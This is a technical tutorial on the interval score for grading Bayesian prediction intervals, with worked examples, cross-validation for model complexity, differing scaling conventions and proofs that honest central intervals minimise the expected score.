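# The interval score: judging Bayesian prediction intervals and choosing model complexity by cross-validation

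## Prediction intervals, Bayesian models and cross-validation

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observation with a probability stated in advance. For example, a weather service might forecast, with 90% probability, that tomorrow's maximum temperature will be between 14 and 19 degrees. The interval score is a formula for grading such a range once the outcome is known. It adds the width of the range to a penalty for any outcome outside it, so lower scores are better. The score can also help an analyst choose between statistical models, and it suits Bayesian models well because they routinely produce prediction intervals.

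Suppose an analyst has forty noisy quarterly readings of the water level in a well, covering ten years. The analyst wants to fit a curve to them and use it to predict the level at dates that have no reading, including one a year after the record ends, with a 90% interval at each date. Two candidates are a straight line and a fifth-degree polynomial, which can bend several times. Both may fit the readings reasonably well and still give very different predictions for year eleven.

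*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis of measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, measured in human working time. It fits four trend shapes, one of them linear, to data running to December 2025. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts diverge sharply.

### The posterior predictive distribution

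A Bayesian model has unknown parameters, which for the well are the coefficients of the line or curve and the size of the noise. The analyst starts from a prior distribution, which expresses what is plausible for those parameters before the data, and updates it with the readings to get a posterior distribution. To predict a new observation ỹ from the data y, the analyst averages the model's predictions over everything the posterior still allows:

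p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

where θ stands for the parameters. The result is the posterior predictive distribution. Its spread has two sources, and the formula keeps them in separate factors, as Stan's *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter of documentation for the Bayesian software Stan, explains. The factor p(ỹ | θ) carries the noise, which would remain even if the analyst knew the parameters exactly. The factor p(θ | y) carries the uncertainty about the parameters, which comes from having only so much data.

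For most models the integral has no closed-form solution, so a computer approximates it by simulation. It draws a value of θ from the posterior, draws a ỹ from the model with that θ, and repeats this a few thousand times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated ỹ values are the ends of a 90% interval.

One case is simple enough to do by hand. Let the water level be flat, so that the readings scatter around a constant mean μ, with a known noise standard deviation σ = 2. The analyst has only five readings, with an average x̄ of 12.1, and a normal prior for μ with mean a = 10 and standard deviation b = 4. Lecture notes on prediction, Duke University's *Notes 13. Prediction*, derive the posterior for μ, which is normal with

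mean a′ = (nb²x̄ + σ²a) / (nb² + σ²) and variance b′² = b²σ² / (nb² + σ²).

With these numbers, a′ is 12.0 and b′² is 0.76. The posterior predictive distribution for the sixth reading is also normal, with mean 12.0 and variance b′² + σ² = 4.76, so its standard deviation is 2.18.

A central interval leaves equal predicted probability below its lower end and above its upper end. For a 90% interval this is 5% on each side, and the 10% total is the significance level α. The 5% and 95% quantiles of a normal distribution lie 1.645 standard deviations from its mean, so the 90% interval is 12.0 ± 1.645 × 2.18, or roughly 8.4 to 15.6. A 95% interval uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and runs from 7.7 to 16.3.

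A prediction interval is different from a credible interval, which is a range for a parameter. The 90% credible interval for μ uses b′ alone and runs from 10.6 to 13.4. Under the model, the mean has a 90% probability of lying in this range, but about half of all new readings would fall outside it. With 500 readings, the credible interval would extend only about 0.15 either side of its centre. The prediction interval would still extend about 3.3 either side because, as Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics* explains, certainty about the mean does not reduce the variability of a single observation.

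Parameter uncertainty still matters. A common shortcut is to treat the estimated mean as if it were exactly μ, which gives x̄ ± 1.96σ as the 95% interval. According to Duke University's notes, with five readings this interval contains the next observation 93% of the time.

For a line or a polynomial the same logic holds, with a little more algebra. Tokdar, in *Prediction*, shows that with normal noise of unknown size and a vague prior, the predictive distribution is a Student t distribution (a normal with heavier tails), and the central interval is

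point prediction ± t × s × √(1 + h)

where t is the relevant Student quantile and s the estimated noise. The 1 under the root is the noise and h is the parameter uncertainty. The value of h depends on how many coefficients the model has and on how far the new date lies from the data. For the forty quarterly readings, √(1 + h) in the middle of the record is 1.01 for the straight line and 1.04 for the fifth-degree polynomial, which is hardly a difference. One year past the end it is 1.06 for the line and 4.4 for the polynomial. At equal estimated noise, the flexible curve therefore has an interval about four times as wide.

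### Too simple and too flexible

The line's narrow interval for year eleven does not make it the better model, because the interval will be in the wrong place if the water level follows a curve.

In *Cross validation for model selection*, a primer for ecologists, Yates, Aandahl and colleagues (2022) define underfitting as the failure to include important predictors, which biases the model, and overfitting as the inclusion of spurious predictors, which makes it imprecise. With polynomials the predictors are the powers of the date, so an underfitted curve cannot follow the real shape, and an overfitted curve has enough freedom to follow the noise. *Cross-validation and Bayes factors*, a textbook chapter, expresses expected squared error as the sum of the squared bias, the variance of the prediction from one data set to another, and noise that no model can remove. Extra complexity usually lowers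 the bias and raises the variance, so the total is lowest at an intermediate level of complexity.

Prediction intervals follow a similar pattern. The University of Pittsburgh course notes *Model Complexity & Information Criteria* (2025) describe it for splines, which are smooth curves built from polynomial pieces, with between 1 and 30 degrees of freedom. A very stiff spline has a narrow credible interval for the mean because it has few coefficients to estimate. But it misses the real shape, and the misfit is counted as noise, so its prediction interval is wide. A very flexible spline fits noise as part of the curve, which shrinks the estimated noise but makes the coefficients very uncertain, so its prediction interval is also wide. In the notes' example, the best-supported spline had 8 degrees of freedom.

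We cannot choose the complexity by comparing how closely the models fit the data in hand, because the more flexible model always fits more closely. *Model Comparison* fits polynomials of degree 1 to 6 to ten cases, and the error on those ten falls at every step. *Model Comparison and Regularization* gives the extreme case, in which a model with ten parameters can reproduce ten observations perfectly by giving each observation its own parameter.

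The size of the distortion is known exactly for least-squares fits. Suppose the well's true trend is a straight line with noise variance σ². With forty readings, the expected mean squared error on the fitted data is 0.95σ² for the line and 0.85σ² for the fifth-degree polynomial. On fresh readings taken at the same dates, it is 1.05σ² for the line and 1.15σ² for the polynomial. The polynomial therefore looks better on the fitted data by 0.10σ², the same amount by which it is worse on fresh readings.

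### Cross-validation

The analyst needs to test each model on readings not used to fit it. Setting aside ten of the forty would do that, but it would waste a quarter of a small data set, and the result would depend considerably on which ten were chosen. Cross-validation leaves out different readings in turn until each has been used for testing.

In the version with k folds, the analyst divides the readings at random into k groups of about equal size. With ten folds and forty readings there are four in each. The analyst leaves out one fold, fits the model to the other thirty-six readings, and predicts the four missing ones. Then the next fold goes out and the first comes back in. After ten fits, every reading has a prediction from a fit that never included it. Yates and colleagues write the resulting estimate as

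Ŝ = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where yᵢ is a held-out observation, ŷᵢ is the prediction for it from the fit without its fold, and L is whatever loss the analyst has chosen. The analyst does the same for each candidate model and compares the averages.

Leave-one-out cross-validation is the limiting case, with as many folds as observations. For the well, that means forty fits to thirty-nine readings each. A Bayesian model needs a new posterior for every fit, which can be slow when each posterior comes from simulation. Cross-validation is popular anyway, which Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, attribute to its simplicity and "apparent universality". It does not always settle the choice of model, though. In the METR example, the leave-one-out scores of the four trend shapes differed by at most about six points, so the choice, and with it the forecast,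 depended largely on the analyst's prior.

The rest depends on the loss L. If L is the squared difference between the observation and the point prediction, the average is the mean squared prediction error (MSPE), probably the most familiar choice. MSPE uses only the centre of the predictive distribution, so two models with the same predicted curve would get the same MSPE even if one had intervals four times as wide as the other's. An analyst who reports 90% intervals therefore has good reason to want a loss that evaluates the intervals.

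### Coverage, width and calibration

Prediction intervals on held-out data are now commonly judged by their coverage, the share of observations that fall inside them, and their average width. *A Bayesian Magnitude-Composition Model for Tree-Size Distributions and Stand-Tables* (2026), for example, leaves out one plot of woodland at a time and reports the coverage and mean width of central 95% posterior predictive intervals, along with a score for the whole predictive distribution.

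Neither coverage nor width is enough to grade intervals on its own. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity covers every observation but is useless, and an interval one millimetre wide will almost never contain the water level. Requiring coverage to match the stated 90% does not solve the problem, because a forecaster who knows nothing about wells could reach 90% by giving an extremely wide range nine times out of ten and a single point the tenth time.

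Less silly forecasters can hit the target too. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds of a forecasting game. In each round nature draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is then normal with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters issue predictive distributions:

| Forecaster | Predictive distribution | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
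|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Knows μ and uses the true distribution | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | Ignores μ and always uses the long-run distribution | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | Mixes the true distribution with one shifted up or down by 1 | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | Picks at random among three faulty forecasts, two shifted and one too wide | 89.5% | 3.62 |

The two forecasters have equally good coverage. The climatological forecaster's long-run distribution is correct on average, but its intervals are 41% wider than they need to be because it does not use the information in μ. In much the same way, a stiff model that misses a real bend in the data can have good coverage but unnecessarily wide intervals.

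Coverage at one level is also a poor guide to coverage at another. The same paper compares three methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest, using 5,136 forecasts. The autoregressive method, which predicts from recent values, had the most accurate coverage of the three at the 90% level, where its intervals covered 90.4% of outcomes, but the least accurate at the 50% level, where they covered 55.6%.

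Gneiting and colleagues state the aim as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which one can measure before observing any outcomes. For intervals, the aim is to make them as narrow as possible while still covering outcomes at the stated rate.

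This principle does not always settle a choice. Suppose the line's held-out 90% intervals contain 34 of the forty readings with an average width of 6, and the polynomial's contain 37 with an average width of 8. The target is 36. With forty readings, chance moves the count by about two in either direction, so both models look reasonably calibrated, and the line is sharper. But the line's six misses could be just outside their intervals or far outside them, and coverage counts them the same either way.

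An analyst comparing prediction intervals needs a way to weigh width against misses. Gneiting and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules, formulas under which an honest forecast gets the best expected score, because they address both calibration and sharpness. The interval score does this for a single interval and accounts for how far outside it an observation falls. *Modeling sea-level change using errors-in-variables integrated Gaussian processes* (2013) reports the score alongside coverage and average width in a ten-fold cross-validation that compares Bayesian sea-level curves with a simple least-squares regression.

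## Computing the interval score

For a central prediction interval [l, u] with significance level α, and an observation y, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) × 1{y < l} + (2/α)(y − u) × 1{y > u}

where 1{ } equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the width of the interval. The second is a penalty for an observation below the interval, and the third a penalty for one above it. At most one penalty can apply, so Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, also write the score as the width plus 2/α times the distance from the observation to the interval. That distance is zero for an observation inside.

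For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so 2/α is 20. The interval [10, 20] then has these scores:

| Observation | Width | Penalty for landing below | Penalty for landing above | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 20.1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 21 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 25 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| 9 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |

The penalty grows in proportion to the observation's distance from the interval. An observation of 20.1 therefore scores only slightly worse than one on the edge, while an observation of 25 scores much worse. A flat penalty for every miss would give 20.1 and 25 the same score. Position inside the interval makes no difference, so 15 and 19.9 both score 10.

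Software sometimes reports the three parts separately. *Interval Score*, the help page of a function in the R package scoringutils, calls them dispersion, overprediction and underprediction. The label "overprediction" is easy to misread. It refers to the penalty for an observation below l, because the forecast was too high.

The multiplier 2/α is 4 for a 50% interval, 20 for a 90% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. A 95% interval should miss less often than a 50% interval, so a miss of the same size adds a larger penalty. A later section covers the choice of α.

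The analyst grades a model by averaging its interval scores over all the observations it predicted. In the well example, the straight line's 90% intervals had an average width of 6 and missed six of the forty readings, while the polynomial's had an average width of 8 and missed three. If both models' misses were by 0.3 on average, the line's penalties add up to 20 × 6 × 0.3 = 36, or 0.9 per reading, for an average score of 6.9. The polynomial's average score is 8.45, so the line has the better score. If the line's misses were by 2 on average, its score would rise to 12 with the same coverage and width, and the polynomial would have the better score.

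The score has the same units as the data, so switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100 (a squared error would be multiplied by 10,000). Measuring the water level from a different zero point doesn't change the score. The score is also symmetric, so a miss of one unit gets the same penalty above and below the interval. Many other scores also have their best expected value at the central interval, for example one that compares logarithms of the endpoints and the observation. But Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that the interval score is the only one of these that is symmetric and doesn't depend on the zero point, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying it by a constant.

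One consequence of the units is that an average over wells with very different fluctuations would mostly reflect the most variable well.

### Two pinball losses

The ends of a central interval are quantiles of the predictive distribution, at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. Statisticians usually grade a predicted quantile by its pinball loss. For a predicted quantile q at level τ, this is

- τ × (y − q) if the observation y is above q
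- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is at or below q.

For the lower end, l, of a 90% interval, τ is 0.05. The penalty per unit of distance from l is 0.05 for an observation above l and 0.95 for one below it, which is 19 times as large. For the upper end, τ is 0.95 and the two rates swap.

The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the two pinball losses. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) give this identity alongside the formula in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*. For a point y inside the interval, the pinball loss is (α/2)(y − l) at the lower end and (α/2)(u − y) at the upper end. These add up to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. For [10, 20], y = 15 and α = 0.1, each end has a pinball loss of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so the score is 20 × 0.5 = 10.

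If y is above u, the lower end still contributes (α/2)(y − l), but the upper end contributes (1 − α/2)(y − u). Since y − l = (u − l) + (y − u), the sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). Multiplying by 2/α gives (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u), which is the width plus the penalty. For y = 21, the losses are 0.05 × 11 = 0.55 and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. They add up to 1.5, so the score is 20 × 1.5 = 30.

For y = 21, the formula splits the score of 30 into a width of 10 and a penalty of 20, whereas the pinball losses split it into 11 for the lower end and 19 for the upper end. The first split is more useful for seeing whether an interval is too wide or misses by too much, while the second shows how well each end does as a separate forecast.

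The identity also connects the score to quantile regression, which fits quantiles without a full predictive distribution. Training such a model by minimising pinball loss at paired levels is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of interval scores (*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, 2021).

### From posterior draws to a score

A Bayesian model fitted by simulation provides a set of posterior draws, each with its own values for the coefficients and the noise. To score the model's interval for one held-out reading, the analyst can proceed as follows:

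1. Take the posterior draws from a fit that left the reading out.
2. For each draw, compute the curve's value at the date of the reading. Add a random noise term, using the noise standard deviation from the same draw. The result is one simulated observation.
3. Sort the simulated observations and take their α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles as l and u. With 1,000 draws and α = 0.1, l lies between the 50th and 51st smallest values, and u between the 950th and 951st.
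4. Put l, u and the actual reading into the formula.

The easiest mistake is to forget the noise in step 2. The quantiles are then those of the curve, and the analyst scores a credible interval as if it were a prediction interval. The R function in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) has separate options for the two intervals, and only the option for observations adds the noise variance to the parameter uncertainty.

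If the model is right, the 90% prediction interval for the flat well with five readings has an expected score of 9.0 for the next reading, while the much narrower 90% credible interval for the mean has a worse expected score of 16.3.

Simulation also introduces an error of its own, because l and u are estimates from a finite number of draws. With S independent draws, the standard error of the quantile at level p is approximately

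√(p(1 − p)/S) / f(q)

where f(q) is the predictive density at that quantile. The density is low in the tails, so few draws land there and extreme quantiles are hard to estimate. For the 2.5% quantile of a standard normal distribution, f(q) is 0.058. The standard error is about 0.08 with 1,000 draws and 0.04 with 4,000. For the 5% quantile it is 0.07 and 0.03. These figures scale with the predictive standard deviation, so with 1,000 draws each end of the well's 95% interval has a standard error of about 0.18.

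Posterior draws often come from a Markov chain, in which each draw depends on the one before, so 4,000 draws may contain only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. S should be this effective number of draws, which most Bayesian software reports.

Suppose the upper end of a standard normal 95% interval comes out 0.08 too high. The score of every observation below it rises by 0.08, and the score of an observation well above it falls by 39 × 0.08, or about 3.1. These changes balance on average because only 2.5% of observations should land above the upper end. They need not balance in a sample of forty, where one or two misses can make up a large part of the total. A change of 3.1 in one observation's score is large compared with the exact interval's expected score of 4.7. If two models have close average scores, it is worth rerunning the calculation with more draws before interpreting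 the difference.

For a line or polynomial with normal noise and a vague prior, the analyst can skip the simulation because the Student t formula in the previous section gives both ends of the interval exactly.

A single infinite interval makes the average score infinite, so the analyst needs to decide in advance how to handle such intervals. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström predicted wine quality ratings with two methods that adjust their significance level as they go, and both sometimes produced infinite intervals. They averaged the score over the finite intervals only and reported the share of infinite ones separately. The ordinary least-squares method had a slightly better average, 3.235 against 3.244, but it also had more infinite intervals, 0.22% against 0.08%. They conclude that it is not obvious which method is better. Dropping the infinite intervals can favour the method that produced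 more of them. Normal and Student t predictive distributions always give finite intervals, so the problem is rarer for Bayesian regression.

### Where the score comes from

In the technical report *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) trace the score back at least to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972), who both worked in Bayesian decision theory. Winkler's paper was about interval estimation of an unknown parameter. Winkler treated the two ends of the interval as an underestimate and an overestimate, attached a loss to each, and derived the interval with the smallest expected loss.

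Weather forecasters later came to a similar formula. Hamill and Wilks (1995), in *A Probabilistic Forecast Contest and the Difficulty in Assessing Short-Range Forecast Uncertainty*, report on a contest that judged how well entrants specified probabilities, whereas other contests judged the error of a single predicted value. The contest used a score equivalent to the interval score at α = 0.5, so a unit of distance outside the interval added four times as much to the score as a unit of width. Hamill and Wilks remarked that a strategy for gaming the score "was not obvious". Gneiting and Raftery explained that this is because the score is proper, so no strategy beats an honest forecast on average. The next section gives the proof.

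The 2004 report introduced the formula under the name "interval score" and tested it on simulated data. In the simulated series, both the expected next value and the amount of noise depend on the current value. Gneiting and Raftery generated 100,000 forecasts from each of three kinds of 95% interval. One used the true quantiles given the current value. Another ignored the current value and always used the long-run quantiles. The last came from earlier work by other authors, who had chosen its width to be as small as possible on average while keeping 95% coverage. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) repeat the results in a revised report with the same title but with the score on a new scale:

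| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average score, 2005 | Average score, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | −9.55 | −0.48 |
| Long-run quantiles | 95.08% | 5.45 | −16.09 | −0.79 |
| Narrowest on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | −10.64 | −0.52 |

Both reports treat larger scores as better, so the true quantiles score best on either scale. Coverage doesn't distinguish the three intervals, and the last is the narrowest on average. But it is narrower because it shrinks to a single point when the noise is largest, which is when a miss is likely to be furthest off. Its average penalty is 6.85, compared with 5.55 for the true quantiles, and this difference outweighs the 0.21 reduction in width.

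Gneiting and Raftery (2007) published the final version under the same title in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. This paper and Winkler's are now the usual references for the score. Brehmer and Gneiting note that several large forecasting competitions have since used some form of the score, as has the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of the epidemic.

Many authors call the interval score the Winkler score or the Winkler interval score. For example, *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) compares 95% confidence intervals by their "Winkler Score", using the formula at the start of this section. One of its methods guarantees full coverage, but its intervals are so wide that it scores above 10, while the best of the other valid methods scores 0.276 on one of the two quantities estimated.

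### Signs and scales

Other papers and programs use different versions of the score, and the most dangerous difference is the sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) treat scores in general as rewards, so higher is better, whereas most recent work treats lower as better, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). An analyst who mixes up the two conventions will choose the worst model.

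The score is also reported on several scales. The 2004 report multiplies it by 2α and reverses the sign. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* multiplies it by α. The 2023 version of the scoringutils function multiplies it by α/2 by default, which gives the sum of the two pinball losses. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, uses the average of the two pinball losses, which is α/4 times the interval score, and calls it the quantile loss. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the Python package scoringrules, defines the score without rescaling and with smaller values as better.

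For the 90% interval [10, 20], the versions give:

| Version | y = 15 | y = 21 | y = 25 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above, and scoringrules | 10 | 30 | 110 | smaller |
| Gneiting and Raftery, 2005 report | −10 | −30 | −110 | larger |
| Gneiting and Raftery, 2004 report | −2 | −6 | −22 | larger |
| *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* | 1 | 3 | 11 | smaller |
| *Interval Score*, default setting | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | smaller |
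| *CLEAR* | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.75 | smaller |

A constant factor doesn't change which model scores best at a single significance level. But when an analyst averages scores over several levels, a factor that contains α changes how much each level counts. Different factors also make published scores hard to compare. Even the 2004 report is inconsistent, since its formula implies a score of about −0.96 for the true quantiles in the simulation, twice the −0.48 in its table.

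The meaning of α can differ too. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) defines α as the probability that the interval covers the observation, so a 90% interval has α = 0.9. Putting 0.9 into the formula at the start of this section would give a multiplier of 2.2 instead of 20, and an observation of 25 would score 21 instead of 110. The scoringutils function avoids this ambiguity by taking the coverage as a percentage, so the user enters 90.

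An analyst can check an unfamiliar function by running it on the interval [10, 20] with observations of 15, 21 and 25. If it returns 10, 30 and 110, it uses the formula above.

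## Why honest central intervals get the best expected score

A forecaster minimizes their expected interval score by reporting the central interval of the distribution they believe in. The proof takes a little calculus. Scores that reward honesty also exist for forecasts other than intervals.

### Proper and strictly proper scores

Suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome Y has the distribution Q, but is free to report some other distribution P. Write S(P, y) for the score if the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for the average score if Y really does follow Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule proper if

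S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper rule, no false report does better than the honest one on average. Under a strictly proper rule, every false report does worse.

*A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* (Garrabrant, 2018) describes a game in which a change to the rules makes honesty the best strategy. A player thinks a statement is true with probability 70%. The player divides a spinner between "true" and "false" in any proportion, spins it, and wins if it lands on the right answer. Dividing the spinner honestly, 70 to 30, wins with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Giving the whole spinner to "true" wins with probability 70%, so the game rewards exaggeration. If the player instead spins twice and wins if either spin is right, no division beats the honest one, which loses 21% of the time, compared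 with 30% for giving the whole spinner to "true".

Many sensible-looking scores have the same flaw as the single spin. For example, Gneiting and Raftery show in their 2004 report that rewarding a forecaster with the predictive density at the observed value is improper. A forecaster who believes in a standard normal distribution earns 0.28 on average by reporting it, but 0.38 by reporting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5. Taking the logarithm of the density gives the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. The criterion that adds predictive variance to squared error, discussed in a later section, is also improper.

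Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, leaves it proper. Gneiting and Raftery warn in their 2005 report that skill scores, which divide the average score by that of a reference forecast to give a "percentage improvement", are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. But for one such score, based on squared errors of probabilities, the gain from dishonesty shrinks to zero as the number of forecasts grows.

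An interval forecaster reports two numbers, not a distribution, so the definition needs adapting. Brehmer and Gneiting call a score "consistent" if reporting the correct value of the requested quantity minimizes the expected score, and "strictly consistent" if no other report does. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean. The interval score is strictly consistent for the central interval, provided the distribution has a finite mean.

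### The derivation

Let the forecaster's belief about Y have density f. The expected score of the interval [l, u] is

E(l, u) = (u − l) + (2/α) ∫ (l − y) f(y) dy + (2/α) ∫ (y − u) f(y) dy

where the first integral runs over outcomes below l and the second over outcomes above u.

Now raise u by a tiny amount δ. The width grows by δ whatever happens. If the outcome lands above u, the penalty falls by (2/α)δ, and this has probability P(Y > u). So the rate of change is

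∂E/∂u = 1 − (2/α) P(Y > u)

which is zero when P(Y > u) = α/2. For a 90% interval, an extra unit of width costs 1 and saves 20 whenever the outcome is above the interval. Extending the interval is worth it as long as that probability is above 5%.

Raising l makes the interval narrower and adds to the penalty for outcomes below it, so the signs reverse:

∂E/∂l = −1 + (2/α) P(Y < l)

and this is zero when P(Y < l) = α/2. Both conditions together describe the central interval. A reader called gjm gives the same derivation for the 90% case in the comments on Garrabrant's post.

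A zero derivative could also mark a maximum, so we need the second derivatives. They are (2/α) f(u) for the upper end and (2/α) f(l) for the lower end, and neither can be negative. The mixed derivative is zero because no term of E involves both ends. The expected score is therefore convex, so it is lowest where both first derivatives are zero.

The minimum is unique if the density is positive around both quantiles. Otherwise, ties can occur. For example, if a forecaster believes that Y has a 95% chance of being below 3 and a 5% chance of being above 7, every u from 3 to 7 gives the same expected score. Moving u from 3 to 7 adds 4 to the width and reduces the expected penalty by 20 × 0.05 × 4 = 4.

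With count data, whole-number endpoints may not leave exactly 5% of the probability in each tail. For a Poisson distribution with mean 3, the 5% and 95% quantiles are 1 and 6, and the interval [1, 6] holds 91.7% of the probability. An honest forecaster of counts will therefore often have coverage above the stated 90%.

The flat well from the first section shows what dishonesty costs. The predictive distribution for the sixth reading has mean 12.0 and standard deviation 2.18. Under that belief, the expected scores at α = 0.1 are:

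| Interval reported | What it is | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 to 13.5 | central 50% interval | 16.0 |
| 9.2 to 14.8 | central 80% interval | 9.7 |
| 8.4 to 15.6 | central 90% interval | 9.0 |
| 7.7 to 16.3 | central 95% interval | 9.4 |
| 6.4 to 17.6 | central 99% interval | 11.4 |
| 9.4 to 16.6 | 90% interval moved up by 1 | 10.0 |

Large errors cost a lot, but small ones cost very little. The derivation gives the exact price. If q is the correct upper quantile, F the cumulative distribution function and u the reported end, the expected score is too high by

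(2/α) ∫ (F(t) − F(q)) dt, with t running from q to u

which for a small error is about f(q)(u − q)²/α. At the well, an upper end that is off by 1 costs about 0.5, while one that is off by 0.1 costs about 0.005. Two models with nearly the same intervals will thus have nearly the same expected score, and it can take a lot of held-out data to tell them apart.

So far f has been the forecaster's belief, but the algebra also holds if f is the true distribution of outcomes. The expected score is then lowest for the interval between the true quantiles, whatever model produced the forecasts. This is why an analyst can use the score to compare models on data.

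This guarantee applies only when one candidate has the true quantiles, in which case no other can beat it in the long run. Usually every candidate is wrong to some extent, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can then rank the candidates differently, even with unlimited data. The interval score penalizes errors at two quantiles, in proportion to the density there, so an analyst who cares about another part of the distribution needs a different score.

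### The general argument for quantiles

Gneiting and Raftery prove a more general result, which uses no derivatives and covers many more scores. Take a single quantile at level τ. The forecaster reports r, the outcome is y, and the forecaster receives the reward

R(r; y) = τ s(r) + (s(y) − s(r)) × 1{y ≤ r} + h(y)

where s is any function that never decreases and h is any function of the outcome. Larger is better here. The theorem is that the true quantile q gets the best expected reward.

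The proof compares q with a report r that is too low. Because F(q) = τ, the terms in s(q) cancel in the expected reward for q. What is left of the difference between the two expected rewards is

∫ s(y) f(y) dy − s(r)(τ − F(r)), with y running from r to q.

Every y in that range is above r, so s(y) is at least s(r). The integral is therefore at least s(r) times the probability of the range, which is τ − F(r). So the difference cannot be negative, and q does at least as well as r. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers a report that is too high.

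A sum of such rewards at several levels is also proper. The interval score uses the levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, with s(y) = 2y/α at both. When the outcome falls inside the interval, the lower level contributes l and the upper level contributes 2y/α − u, so the sum is −(u − l) + 2y/α. Choosing h(y) = −2y/α cancels the last term and leaves minus the width.

The 2005 report prints −x/α instead, where x is the outcome. This must be a slip, because with the interval [10, 20], an outcome of 15 and α = 0.1, it would give a reward of 140 rather than −10. The 2004 report has the same slip on its own scale, where s(x) = 4x is paired with −2x instead of −4x. Neither slip affects the theorem, since h depends only on the outcome, and both reports print the interval score correctly.

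Other choices of s also give scores that reward honest reports. Garrabrant recommends working with logarithms when the answer must be positive, so that the lower end of the interval still matters. On the original scale, a forecaster whose interval runs from 0.1 to 100 gains almost nothing by doubling the lower end to 0.2. The forecaster's best report is the same on both scales, because taking logarithms preserves the order of outcomes and so maps quantiles to quantiles. But the penalties differ, so the two scales may rank imperfect models differently.

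The same reasoning applies to intervals with unequal tails. If the multiplier for outcomes above the interval is w, the best upper end leaves probability 1/w above it. Someone who worries more about high water than low could aim for 2% above and 8% below, with multipliers of 50 and 12.5. The interval still has 90% coverage, but the score now penalizes a miss above the interval more than an equal miss below it.

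### What the score leaves out

The interval score depends on a forecaster's distribution only through two quantiles. A forecaster who believes in a standard normal distribution reports −1.645 to 1.645 as the 90% interval. A forecaster who believes in a uniform distribution between about −1.83 and 1.83 reports the same interval, despite thinking an outcome of 2 is impossible. A third, whose distribution has two peaks and almost no probability near zero, could report it too. All three get the same score on every outcome, so the interval score, though proper, is not strictly proper as a score for whole distributions.

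It also doesn't reward every interval with the right coverage. An exponential distribution with mean 1 makes a good example because it is very lopsided, with its highest density at zero and a long tail to the right. At the 90% level:

| Interval | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, 0.05 to 3.00 | 2.94 | 1.03 | 3.97 |
| Shortest, 0 to 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 4.30 |

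Both intervals contain the outcome with probability 90%. The shortest interval misses only on the right, where outcomes can be far away. Raising its upper end slightly adds 1 to the score per unit of width but reduces the expected penalty by 20 × 0.10 = 2, so the expected score improves. Raising its lower end slightly also improves the expected score, because outcomes very close to zero are rare and the penalty for missing them is tiny.

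This matters for Bayesian models because some software reports highest-density intervals, which are the shortest intervals when the distribution has one peak. For normal or Student t predictions, they are the same as the central intervals. For skewed predictions, such as those for rainfall or waiting times, scoring highest-density intervals makes a good model look worse than it is. Taking quantiles of the simulated observations, as in the previous section, avoids the problem.

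Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for the kinds of distributions that matter in practice, no score rewards reporting the shortest interval instead of the central one. A score does exist for the related modal interval, where the forecaster fixes the length in advance and looks for the position with the highest probability of containing the outcome.

There is also no score that gives all 90% intervals the same expected value and every other interval a worse one. Suppose that [0, 10] has probability 90% under two possible beliefs, while [5, 15] has probability 95% under one and 85% under the other. Such a score would have to give [0, 10] a strictly better expected value than [5, 15] under each belief, since [5, 15] is not a 90% interval under either. If a forecaster gives each belief a weight of one half, the expected score is the average of the two expected scores, so [0, 10] is still strictly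 better. But for this forecaster [5, 15] also has a probability of exactly 90%, so the two intervals should tie, which is a contradiction.

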